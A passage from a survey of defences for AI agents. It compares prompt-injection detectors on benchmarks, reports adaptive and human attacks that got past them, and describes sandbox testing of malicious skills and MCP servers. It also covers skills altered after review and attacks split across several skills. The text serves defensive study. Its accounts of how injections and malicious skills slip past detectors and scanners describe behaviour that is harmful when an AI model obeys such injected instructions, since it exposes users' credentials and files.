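Liu tested 15 detectors on the AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The table shows four of the detectors. The first two columns of figures are for AgentDojo results with no attacks, at the default threshold. The last three give the share of injections caught when the detector flags 1% of harmless text.

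| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, probably because its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test were not among those texts, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. Having seen the wording of an attack before seems to matter much less. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. It caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained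 on and 55.8% of the others.

Horizon-Labs, a detector released in 2026, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found no overlap between the sources of those training examples and the test attacks, so the detector's results are good evidence that training on realistic tool output helps. The detector could give an operator both a low false positive rate and useful detection, at least against fixed attacks.

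These differences also help explain why published figures for the same detector can disagree so much. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of attacks on AgentDojo, but Lan and colleagues found that it missed more than 90% in their tests at its default threshold. About three quarters of their 47,611 test texts came from BIPIA, where Liu also found that Prompt Guard 2 caught few attacks.

### Attacks that adapt to the detector

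All the detection rates so far are for attacks that nobody had adjusted to the detector. Four of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were detectors: Protect AI's, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial service Model Armor. The automated attacker received the detector's score after each attempt and could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

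| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. The study did not measure false positive rates directly, but the lost tasks are consistent with the false alarms that Liu measured for PIGuard and Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still partially resist the attack if its threshold were set for an acceptable false positive rate. With Prompt Guard, the agent completed almost as many legitimate tasks as without it, but the classifier did little to stop the adaptive attack.

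The agent's own model also made a large difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a detector, so any detector would have looked perfect on that test. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a detector, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor.

People did even better than the automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. People and the automated attacker both attempted the same 29 scenarios, which covered detectors and other defences. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single automated run, but the best individual who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

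Real attackers may rarely see a detector's score or get hundreds of attempts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, which did not know what defence it faced and learned only how often each injection had succeeded. The attacker had six rounds to improve an injection, and the same injection had to work on agents carrying out different requests. The study covered ten defences: two that change the prompt, four that filter incoming text and four that restrict what the agent may do.

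With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injected text. Without a defence, 52.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded, so PIGuard prevented nearly half of those successes. However, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector each reduced the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks by between a quarter and a half with every model.

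The 28.0% figure depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's rate rose only from zero to 4.6%. A detector needs to stop fewer attacks when the model behind it already resists most of them.

### PIShield's resistance to adaptive attack

PIShield appears to be an exception. Zou and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the probe and the models involved, more than either of the other studies allowed. PIShield still missed only 2% of the adaptive attacks on one set of texts and none on three others. It also missed an average of 1.4% of fixed attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts.

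But the attacker used its access much less effectively. Its optimisation method made small changes to a text, guided by the model's internal calculations, and ran for 100 steps on 100 texts from each set. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable against language models, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They had more success with human attackers and with automated ones that rewrite whole passages, neither of which Zou and colleagues tried. The result shows that PIShield can withstand one kind of attack with a modest amount of optimisation, but it may still be vulnerable to the kinds that defeated the other detectors.

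The test texts also favour a detector that looks for instructions. They came from short tasks, such as answering a question about a passage or classifying a review, with no tools or agent. Harmless texts in these tasks rarely contain instructions, so a text that does contain one is almost always an attack. An agent's inbox is full of legitimate requests, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag them.

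PIGuard's results suggest that error rates could depend heavily on which texts are used for testing. In the PIShield tests, PIGuard flagged 0.7% of harmless texts and missed 70% of attacks. On AgentDojo, at the same default threshold, it flagged 20% of harmless results and missed about 26% of attacks. PIShield's error rates could change just as much on tool results, but neither AutoDojo nor Nasr and colleagues tested PIShield. A probe may well be better than a small fine-tuned classifier because it can use what a much larger model has learned, but the published test is not enough to tell how well it would protect an agent.

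### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have improved since these studies, and a sufficiently robust model would have little need for a detector. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested how robust newer models are. The attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared what they learned, had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The researchers turned off the safety classifiers around Google's Gemini models to test the models themselves.

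Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after all 320. None of the other six models resisted in more than 10% of scenarios after 320 attempts, and the three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each resisted in 1%.

These figures are for attacking agents that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Attackers that used Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A model or detector that withstands today's attackers may therefore become less secure when attackers get a better model.

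The attacker's goal in each scenario was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. A model that follows such an instruction might still refuse to send money to a stranger, so the results probably overstate the risk of obvious theft. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into something harmful.

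In a smaller test with Google's external defences switched on, an adaptive attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. In the main test, without those defences, attacks on the same model succeeded in 99% of scenarios. The defences can't be credited with the whole difference, because the smaller test also had a weaker attacker, far fewer attempts and openly malicious goals.

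### Judging a passage without the user's task

A detector that receives only the text of an input cannot always distinguish injected instructions from legitimate ones, even with better training, because the same words can be either. Suppose an agent reads a shared to-do list with an entry that asks it to pay a plumber's invoice. The agent should pay if the user wrote the entry and asked it to work through the list. Paying would be a mistake if a stranger added the entry, or if the user only wanted to know how many entries there were. The detector must give the entry the same score in each case, so any threshold will either block the legitimate request or allow the attack.

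Successful attackers exploit the resemblance between some injections and ordinary messages. Nasr and colleagues report that many of the injections that got past detectors were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user's instructions. A detector that flagged them would also have flagged many ordinary messages.

Ma and colleagues found the same weakness when they sorted tasks by how much the user had left open. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said. Success rates on these open-ended tasks ranged from 46% to 54% with PIGuard, DataFilter and Protect AI's detector. Three of the four defences that restrict the agent's actions kept the rate at 11% or less for every type of task.

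One possible solution is to give the detector the user's request along with the text. Liu tried this with two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, asking each whether a tool result was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the injections on AgentDojo and τ-bench. They did much better than PIGuard but worse than Horizon-Labs, which doesn't receive the request. Larger models might do better. Giving the request to Sheltron, a small detector that can accept it, made its results worse, but its developers had not documented that use.

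Detection also depends on what the model is asked. Liu's prompt asked about actions, and one of the two models caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's question, for example by making it reverse the text. Nearly all the detectors did badly on injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, with its BIPIA training, caught 93% of these, but the next best detector caught 39%.

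Even a perfect understanding of the user's request would not let the agent identify injected entries in the to-do list. A user who asks the agent to complete every entry has authorised whatever the list contains, so a stranger's entry matches the request as well as the user's own. The agent would need to know who wrote each entry, but it cannot reliably tell from the text alone because a stranger can sign any name.

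## Running a skill or tool in a sandbox to observe its behaviour

Static scanners and detectors examine an input's contents. An operator can also test a skill or an MCP server by installing it on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value, letting an agent use it, and recording what happens. This dynamic analysis takes minutes per component instead of a fraction of a second, so operators often run a faster check first to reduce the number of components they need to test.

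### An observed run, step by step

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a procedure for testing skills that a static scanner has flagged. Suppose the scanner reports that a skill may read the user's SSH key (a file that lets a developer log in to other machines) and send it to a stranger. The test then goes as follows:

1. The tester creates a temporary sandbox containing a fictional user's files. Among them is a fake SSH key with a canary in it, a string that is different for every run.
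2. The tester installs the skill and gives an agent an ordinary request that should lead it to use the skill, such as a task in a private code repository.
3. While the agent works, monitoring software records its tool calls, the programs it starts, the files those programs open and the network traffic they send.
4. Fixed rules compare the record with the scanner's report. If the canary appears in an outgoing request, the report is confirmed.

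A sandbox for ordinary malware runs the suspect program directly, but a sandbox for a skill also needs an agent, because the instructions in SKILL.md do nothing until an agent reads them. Much of what the sandbox records is system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or contacts a network address. Code that steals a file has to open the file and send it somewhere, even if an attacker has disguised the code.

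Under the rules, a report counts as refuted only if the agent demonstrably reached the suspicious step, the monitoring was complete, and the predicted harm did not follow. Any other run that fails to confirm the report is inconclusive, including one in which the agent refused to use the skill or ran out of time. Zhao and colleagues scanned 66,157 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace and put the 2,473 suspicious ones through this procedure. After reviewing the static and runtime evidence by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, 88% of which came from two publishers.

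Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox often has an innocent explanation. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 762 skills did something suspicious in the sandbox, such as contacting an address missing from their documentation, but the researchers confirmed only 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and programs for testing security. The harmless city-weather skill from the earlier example would also look suspicious because it would send the fake key to the weather service.

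### Following a secret through the run

Searching network traffic for a canary fails if the skill encrypts the secret before sending it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with SkillDetonate, a sandbox that tracks where the secret goes instead of looking for its text. When a program opens a sensitive file, the sandbox supplies a marker in place of the contents. It then treats as marked every file the program writes and anything written by other programs that read those files. The agent also sees only the marker, so if the marker appears in one of its later commands, the data must have come from the sensitive file. The sandbox reports a theft when marked data goes to a network address that is not on an approved list. A second rule covers damage to the machine, such as writing outside permitted folders.

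On 600 benchmark skills, 450 of them malicious, SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 2% of the benign ones. With the tracking switched off, it detected almost as many malicious skills (95.8%) but flagged 16% of the benign ones, because it could no longer distinguish a skill that reads a secret and also uses the network from one that sends the secret over the network.

SkillDetonate also caught about 87% of 622 malicious skills found in real use. Ji and colleagues left out another 81 because they could not reproduce the attacks in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate on the full set would be about 77%. The 2% false positive rate comes only from benchmark skills, so it could be higher for real ones.

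### Combining static, dynamic and model-based evidence

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) combines a static scan and a sandbox run with a review by language models. The static scan applies 58,674 pattern rules from collections for finding malware and backdoors in ordinary software. Each match has a severity of low, medium or high, and serves only as evidence for the later review.

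For the dynamic stage, Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill in a container for up to five minutes. The researchers instructed the agent to create harmless dummy inputs and try only safe operations, such as tests and dry runs. They did not plant decoy secrets. If the skill calls for something dangerous, like sending out credentials or running unknown code from the internet, the agent skips that step and writes down the instruction and why it skipped it. Monitoring software separately records system calls, network traffic and file changes.

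The scoring rules separate the agent's statements from these records. If the agent writes that it refused to send credentials, that statement is not evidence that they were sent. It also doesn't prove that nothing was sent, because an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong or incomplete. The network record is better evidence of whether anything was sent. The refusal can still count against the skill if the refused instruction can be traced to SKILL.md or another of the skill's files. Truong-Le and colleagues also warn that a run without any malicious action is not enough to call a skill benign.

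Each suspicious pattern in the evidence starts with a score of 40, 70 or 100, depending on its severity. The detector multiplies this by a factor for the quality of the evidence: 0.45 for a statement with no traceable source, 0.70 for an instruction traced to the skill, 1.00 for behaviour observed in the run, and 1.15 for behaviour that several independent records confirm. It then combines the results:

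score = min(100, *e*_max + 0.1 × (sum of the other pattern scores) + *B*),

where *e*_max is the highest pattern score and *B* is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. A total of at least 35 counts as malicious. For example, a medium-severity instruction found in SKILL.md scores 70 × 0.70 = 49, which is enough even if the agent never carried it out. An untraceable remark about an attack is capped at 25 and cannot reach the threshold by itself. The researchers did not test how much their results depend on these particular numbers.

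In the last stage, a planning model assigns questions to several smaller models. An evaluating model then compares all the evidence with the skill's stated purpose and gives a verdict that cites specific files or records. If the evidence is unclear, the models can investigate for up to three rounds before referring the skill to a person, though this never happened in the test.

The researchers developed the system on 560 skills and tested it on another 140. To measure what each kind of evidence contributed, they gave the same reviewing models different evidence about the same test skills:

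| Evidence given to the reviewing models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the skill | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped the reviewers catch nine more malicious skills and cut the false alarms from 21 to 5. Static findings alone cut the false alarms to 3 but made the reviewers much too lenient, so they missed 52 of the 80 malicious skills. Adding the static findings to the sandbox record helped the reviewers catch five more than the sandbox record alone. Cisco's scanner with a language model also caught 68 of the malicious skills, but it flagged 40 of the benign ones. The comparison favours the combined system because its planner and evaluator ran on a 122-billion-parameter model, while Cisco's scanner used an 8-billion-parameter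 one.

Some of the benefit of the sandbox record may come from Claude Opus 4.8 reading the skills rather than running them. Opus, a stronger model than the reviewers, inspected each skill's instructions and listed those it considered unsafe. One could separate the two effects by giving the reviewers comments that Opus wrote from the text alone, without running anything.

The final review can also introduce errors. In one false alarm, a research skill used an API key, and its documented installation command downloaded and ran a script from the vendor. The skill's sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, and one finding described the command as benign. The evaluating model still judged the skill to be malware, with a score of 92.

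Liu and colleagues found so few malicious skills in registries that, at that rate, only about 1.6% of the skills the system flagged would be malicious. The system would be more useful for examining skills that another scanner had already flagged.

### When the agent does not carry out the attack

In most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read a harmful instruction but did not follow it. Better safety training could make such misses more common. A skill that one agent ignores may still succeed with another, so whether the test detects an attack depends partly on the model it uses.

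Testers have to decide how to count such runs. Zhao and colleagues call them inconclusive, which avoids blaming a skill for something that did not happen but leaves more cases for people to settle. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) instead has a verdict of "harmful blocked", alongside harmful executed, benign executed and uncertain. In one test, a skill for summarising reports contained a script that would send the agent's login details to a remote server if the report included certain words. The agent inspected the script and refused to run it, but the auditor still classified the skill as malicious. That verdict seems right, but it depends on reading the code correctly, so it can go wrong in the same ways as static analysis.

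Their auditor caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and flagged 4 of 50 benign ones. They also had an attacker repeatedly rewrite 20 malicious skills. Two static scanners went from catching all 20 to catching none within two rounds, while the auditor still caught 19 or 20 in every round. But the attacker chose its rewrites using the static scanners' scores and received no feedback from the auditor, so the test does not show how well the auditor would withstand an attacker trying to get past the sandbox.

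### Testing MCP servers

A program can test an MCP server's tools without an agent by calling them directly. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes an auditor that starts a server in a container and sends hostile arguments to its tools. A monitor records any commands the server runs, files it opens and connections it makes. The auditor also has a static stage, which searches the code and tool descriptions for signs that the server can do any of these things.

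In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static stage flagged both of the servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, because it had no JavaScript parser. The dynamic stage flagged all nine. This result illustrates that observing a server as it runs works regardless of programming language, but it does not show that this method finds flaws a suitable static analyser would miss.

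The sample was also small, at nine servers, and included no harmless ones, so the test could not measure false alarms. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same dynamic score, 60.7, although their problems ranged from injected instructions to outdated packages. The score may mostly reflect what any JavaScript server does at startup, in which case a harmless server could score just as high.

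Dynamic tests have a clear advantage for servers that run on someone else's machine, because the tester often cannot see the code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes such tests for MCP servers on the public internet, including tests that send malformed messages and hostile arguments.

### The number and variety of runs

Each run follows only one path through a skill. Even with the same request, a model may choose different commands the next time, and Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once. If a harmful behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

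(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A tester who runs a skill ten times would miss a behaviour that appears in 10% of runs about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Reducing that to 5% would take 29 runs. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per skill, 29 runs would take about 74 minutes, which is practical for a few suspicious skills but slow for a whole registry. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times, which would miss such a behaviour between 59% and 73% of the time if the runs were independent.

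Repeating the same test may add much less than this calculation suggests. Suppose a skill attacks whenever the user's request mentions a payment, and one request in ten does. Ten runs, each with a randomly chosen request, would miss the attack 35% of the time. Ten runs that all used the same randomly chosen request would miss it 90% of the time. Varying the requests, files and models is usually better than repeating one set-up.

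Some attacks depend on conditions that no sandbox run meets, so repeating the run doesn't help. Liu and colleagues describe a skill that downloaded its harmful code only on a production machine, with administrator rights and outside working hours. In their sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session, because something stored in the first would take effect in a later one. A skill can also be written to behave harmlessly if it detects signs of a test.

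More realistic sandboxes can expose some of these attacks. The auditor built by Lan and Xiao first works out which tools and data a skill might misuse, then prepares files, fake credentials and a request to suit. If the run fails for an ordinary reason, such as a missing file, a model repairs the set-up and tries again. If a skill needs an outside service, the auditor provides a stand-in, such as a fake Gmail command that records what the skill tries to do. Lan and Xiao acknowledge that a skill that appears safe in these tests may still be malicious. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, including those a normal model would refuse. Such an agent could reveal many of the attacks that SkillDetonate missed, provided the sandbox contained everything the attacks needed.

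### Environments that imitate the tools

In some test environments, a language model receives each tool call and writes a plausible result, so no tool actually runs. ToolEmu, an early example from 2024, used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 144 test cases. According to Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, this took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for real sandboxes. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real risks. Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, but it measures the share of reported failures that the reviewers did not confirm, not how often ToolEmu would flag safe behaviour.

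ToolEmu tests the agent, whereas the sandboxes described above test the component. It can show that an agent sends an email to the wrong person or deletes a file without asking, and even the safest agent tested had such failures 23.9% of the time. Because the tool's code never runs, ToolEmu cannot detect hidden behaviour in it. If a weather skill secretly uploaded the user's files, a model imitating the skill from its description would only return a forecast.

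Imitation has become more convincing since then. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to imitate tools when forecasting how an unreleased model will behave, and another copy of GPT-5.4 had difficulty telling the simulated runs from real ones. Long tasks may still cause problems, since *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites evidence that models predict the results of programs less accurately as the number of linked changes grows. *AgentCanary* (2026) runs real tools partly because they can expose failures that depend on earlier steps or on a partly completed task.

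## Content that changes or combines after it has been checked

A scan or a sandbox run examines a component as it is on the day of the test. The agent may load that component weeks later, and its author may have changed it in the meantime. Security engineers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. With the city-weather skill, an attack through the gap could go like this:

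1. On Monday, an operator scans city-weather, finds nothing wrong and approves it.
2. On Wednesday, the author replaces forecast.py with a script that uploads the user's files.
3. On Friday, a user asks about the weather, and the agent runs the new script under Monday's approval.

The scanner correctly assessed the files it examined on Monday, but the operator's approval covered anything called city-weather. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) lists approvals that a system checks once and then trusts forever as one of four root causes of the field's problems. The coding tool Cursor had a flaw of this kind, which its developers fixed in July 2025. According to theorydelta, an anonymous field guide, once a user had approved a configuration file, Cursor would run later versions of it without asking again.

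The gap can also last only seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a browser, gives the example of an agent that decides to buy something at the displayed price. The page refreshes with a higher price before the agent clicks, but the purchase button looks the same. In other cases the action comes before the check. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since patched, that let a hostile project run code or steal API keys before the user confirmed that the project was trustworthy.

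### A skill with its instructions on a web page

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated the gap with a skill that claimed to build web pages using Stitch, a design tool from Google. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill referred the agent to a website AIR controlled for installation instructions, where the link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR also advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner the firm tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. AIR then replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to the firm.

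The package never changed, so scanning it again would have given the same result. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, notes that the text would have been good practice in an honest skill and that only the address was wrong. A reviewer would have had to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice the error.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them by the email addresses that came back, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed the total. AIR was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills, which gave it a reason to publicise a large number. Other press coverage, such as *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), attributes the figure to AIR and so adds no separate evidence.

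The method is much better supported than the number. Hoppe traced the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, and found the file still available in September. About three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past the detector on OpenClaw's marketplace, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the skills.sh registry. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that three of the firm's four skills took less than an hour to devise and build. These tests confirm that an attacker can easily pass these scanners, but they don't show how many agents a skill would reach afterwards.

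### Copied skills that later turned malicious

Criminals used the same gap in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's public source code to an account with a similar name |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still identical to the originals |
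| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository but leaves the skills unchanged |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a setup document that instructs agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys |
| 2 August | The registry and GitHub remove the skills, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs |

A reviewer who compared the skills with the originals before 11 July would have found no difference. On the day they changed, six of them already had a combined 46,600 installs, and the leading one was eighth on the registry's trending list. By 2 August, the whole family had passed 1.7 million installs. That figure counts installs, not people, and Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. Removing the skills from the registry did not remove them from users' machines, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than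 ever* notes.

The attacker also put similar malware in two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. Researchers have watched PyPI for years, which probably explains part of the difference. The packages also carried the malware when they first appeared, whereas the skills had built up a record of harmless use.

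### Skills that are harmless apart

A component that never changes can still become dangerous when a user installs another one beside it. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, give the example of two skills by different authors. A backup skill copies the user's login keys into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder, which it treats as diagnostic files, to a public site. Each has a legitimate purpose, but an injected instruction on a web page could lead an agent to use one after the other and publish the keys.

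A scanner that examines one skill at a time cannot find this problem, so some researchers check the whole installed set. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, list each skill's capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and define ten forbidden combinations. If *C(a)* and *C(b)* are the capabilities of two skills, the check flags the pair when some forbidden combination *F* satisfies

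*F* ⊆ *C(a)* ∪ *C(b)*.

For example, a skill that can only read files and a skill that can only send data would each pass if checked separately, but would fail if checked together.

Of 1,520 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace, 651 passed when checked individually. The check flagged 22% of the 211,575 pairs they form. From a human audit of 200 flagged combinations, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the flags were real risks. A user with 20 such skills has 190 pairs, so at these rates the check would flag about 42, most of them false alarms.

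A combination of skills that is dangerous in theory may also make little practical difference. Wang and colleagues gave Claude models pairs of skills that together could download and run a program, then asked the models to do so. Haiku 4.5 at least started the download in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers varied the skills but not the request, compliance was highest with no skills installed. The agent's own tools were presumably enough for the job, and if so, the model's willingness mattered more than the pair of skills.

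Gandhi and colleagues apply a stricter test, using a scanner that looks for an actual route from one skill to another, such as a file that one writes and the other reads. Among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, it found only two dangerous combinations, and the researchers confirmed both with working attacks. Wang and colleagues' audit implies that about 4% of pairs of individually safe skills are risky. The two studies used different collections of skills, but much of the disagreement probably arises because Wang and colleagues counted capabilities that could combine, while Gandhi and colleagues counted connections they had traced.

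### Attacks spread across several skills

An attacker who controls several skills can design them to be harmful only when combined. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 213 such cases based on real marketplace skills, with about three skills in each. In one example, a severe drug-interaction warning disappears before it reaches the doctor, although each change to the skills has a plausible clinical reason.

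Across three agents and eight models, the attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average. Each model's average across the three agents ranged from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3 72B. When the researchers restored one of three altered skills to its original form, the success rate fell to between 13% and 18%, so most of the harm depended on the combination of all three.

Zhu and colleagues kept only cases that had already succeeded in a sandbox, so the 89.4% is not the chance that a new attack of this kind would work. A real attacker would also need to get all the skills onto one machine. That is plausible where users install a publisher's whole suite at once, but Zhu and colleagues do not know how often it happens.

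Scanners could barely distinguish the altered skills from the originals. Five scanners that examine skills individually passed 87% to 94% of the altered skills and 91% to 97% of the originals. The pass rates are high partly because the researchers had used one of the five to review skills and revised any that failed. The strictest scanner flagged 13.4% of altered skills and 8.7% of originals. If its flags were independent, blocking every flagged skill would disrupt about 35% of three-skill attacks but also remove at least one skill from about 24% of harmless sets of three.

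Examining the skills together helped little. Three scanners that did so still passed 82% to 83% of the altered sets. Four defences that monitor the agent as it runs missed 82.5% to 91.8% of the attacks, because the skills stayed within their declared capabilities. A prototype scanner did better by having a language model summarise each skill's behaviour and then describe a situation in which the skills together would do harm. It cut the pass rate by more than 30 percentage points for attacks in which each skill builds on the one before, but by less for other kinds.

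### Pinning versions and hashes

An operator can reduce the risk of content changing after review by approving specific content instead of a name. Pinning a version means installing version 1.4, for example, and refusing any other until someone has reviewed it. But a publisher may be able to change the files behind a version number. A hash is stricter because it is a short fingerprint calculated from the files, and changing a single character produces a different one. The agent's software recalculates the hash before loading a skill and stops if it differs from the approved value.

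Pinning protects users when an attacker takes over an honest publisher. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers put a credential stealer into genuine MemTensor packages in September 2026. An operator who had pinned an earlier, clean version would not have received it. The campaign of fake skills that Zahn described also spread through trusted accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) says that AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories, including 20 that belonged to real developers and had been altered with a stolen access token.

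Pinning only preserves whatever the operator approved. An operator who pinned the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept the clean files, but one who first installed them on 12 July would have pinned the malicious ones. AIR's skill would have matched its hash throughout, because the hash covers the link but not the page it points to. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version, and it doesn't prevent dangerous combinations of skills, because each skill can still match its hash.

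### Scanning again after a change

The Hacker News advises operators to get skills through a single source they control and to recheck them whenever anything changes. A hash mismatch is a convenient signal to recheck. The Paperclip copies gained a plain instruction to download and immediately run a program, which even simple pattern rules can match, so rescanning them promptly might well have caught it. But a second scan misses the same kinds of attack as the first. For a skill like AIR's, the scanner would also have to keep checking the linked page, and a website can show a scanner different content than it shows an agent.

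Installing a new skill changes the set, even if the existing skills stay the same. Gandhi and colleagues therefore compare each new skill with those already installed. On a benchmark of 1,325 sets of skills, their scanner found 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its warnings were correct. The 213 attacks above come from a different benchmark, so the scanner could do much worse against skills that an attacker has designed to look harmless.

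### Keeping instructions inside the package

A registry could refuse any skill that sends the agent elsewhere for instructions. Authors would have to copy the documentation into the package, where a scanner could read it and a hash would cover it. This rule would have excluded AIR's skill. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation already warns that skills that fetch content from outside addresses are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

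The rule would leave most outside dependencies in place. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a survey of skill marketplaces, recorded 202 findings of untrusted external instructions but 703 listings with unvetted third-party components, such as code the skill relies on. Copied documentation also goes out of date. A coding agent that notices this may look up the current page itself, and the operator would then have to screen ordinary web content again.

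### Checking at the moment of use

Checking content just before the agent acts on it leaves the least time for the content to change. The agent's software should save one copy of a downloaded script, check it and run that same copy, because a second download could differ from the one it checked. Saving a copy is not enough when the content stays on someone else's server. The shopping agent can read the price again just before it clicks, but only the shop can guarantee that the order goes through at that price.

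Measured gains from late checks are modest so far. Rashidi describes an experiment on 66 tasks that combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that merge the check and the action into one step. Together, the three measures reduced the share of runs with a time-of-check flaw from 12% to 8%.

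## Confining what an agent's code can reach

Every check described so far will sometimes pass a malicious script. Confinement limits what such a script can reach, whatever it contains. A test sandbox holds only fake secrets, but a confined agent has to work on real files, so someone must decide which files it needs.

### Three places for the boundary

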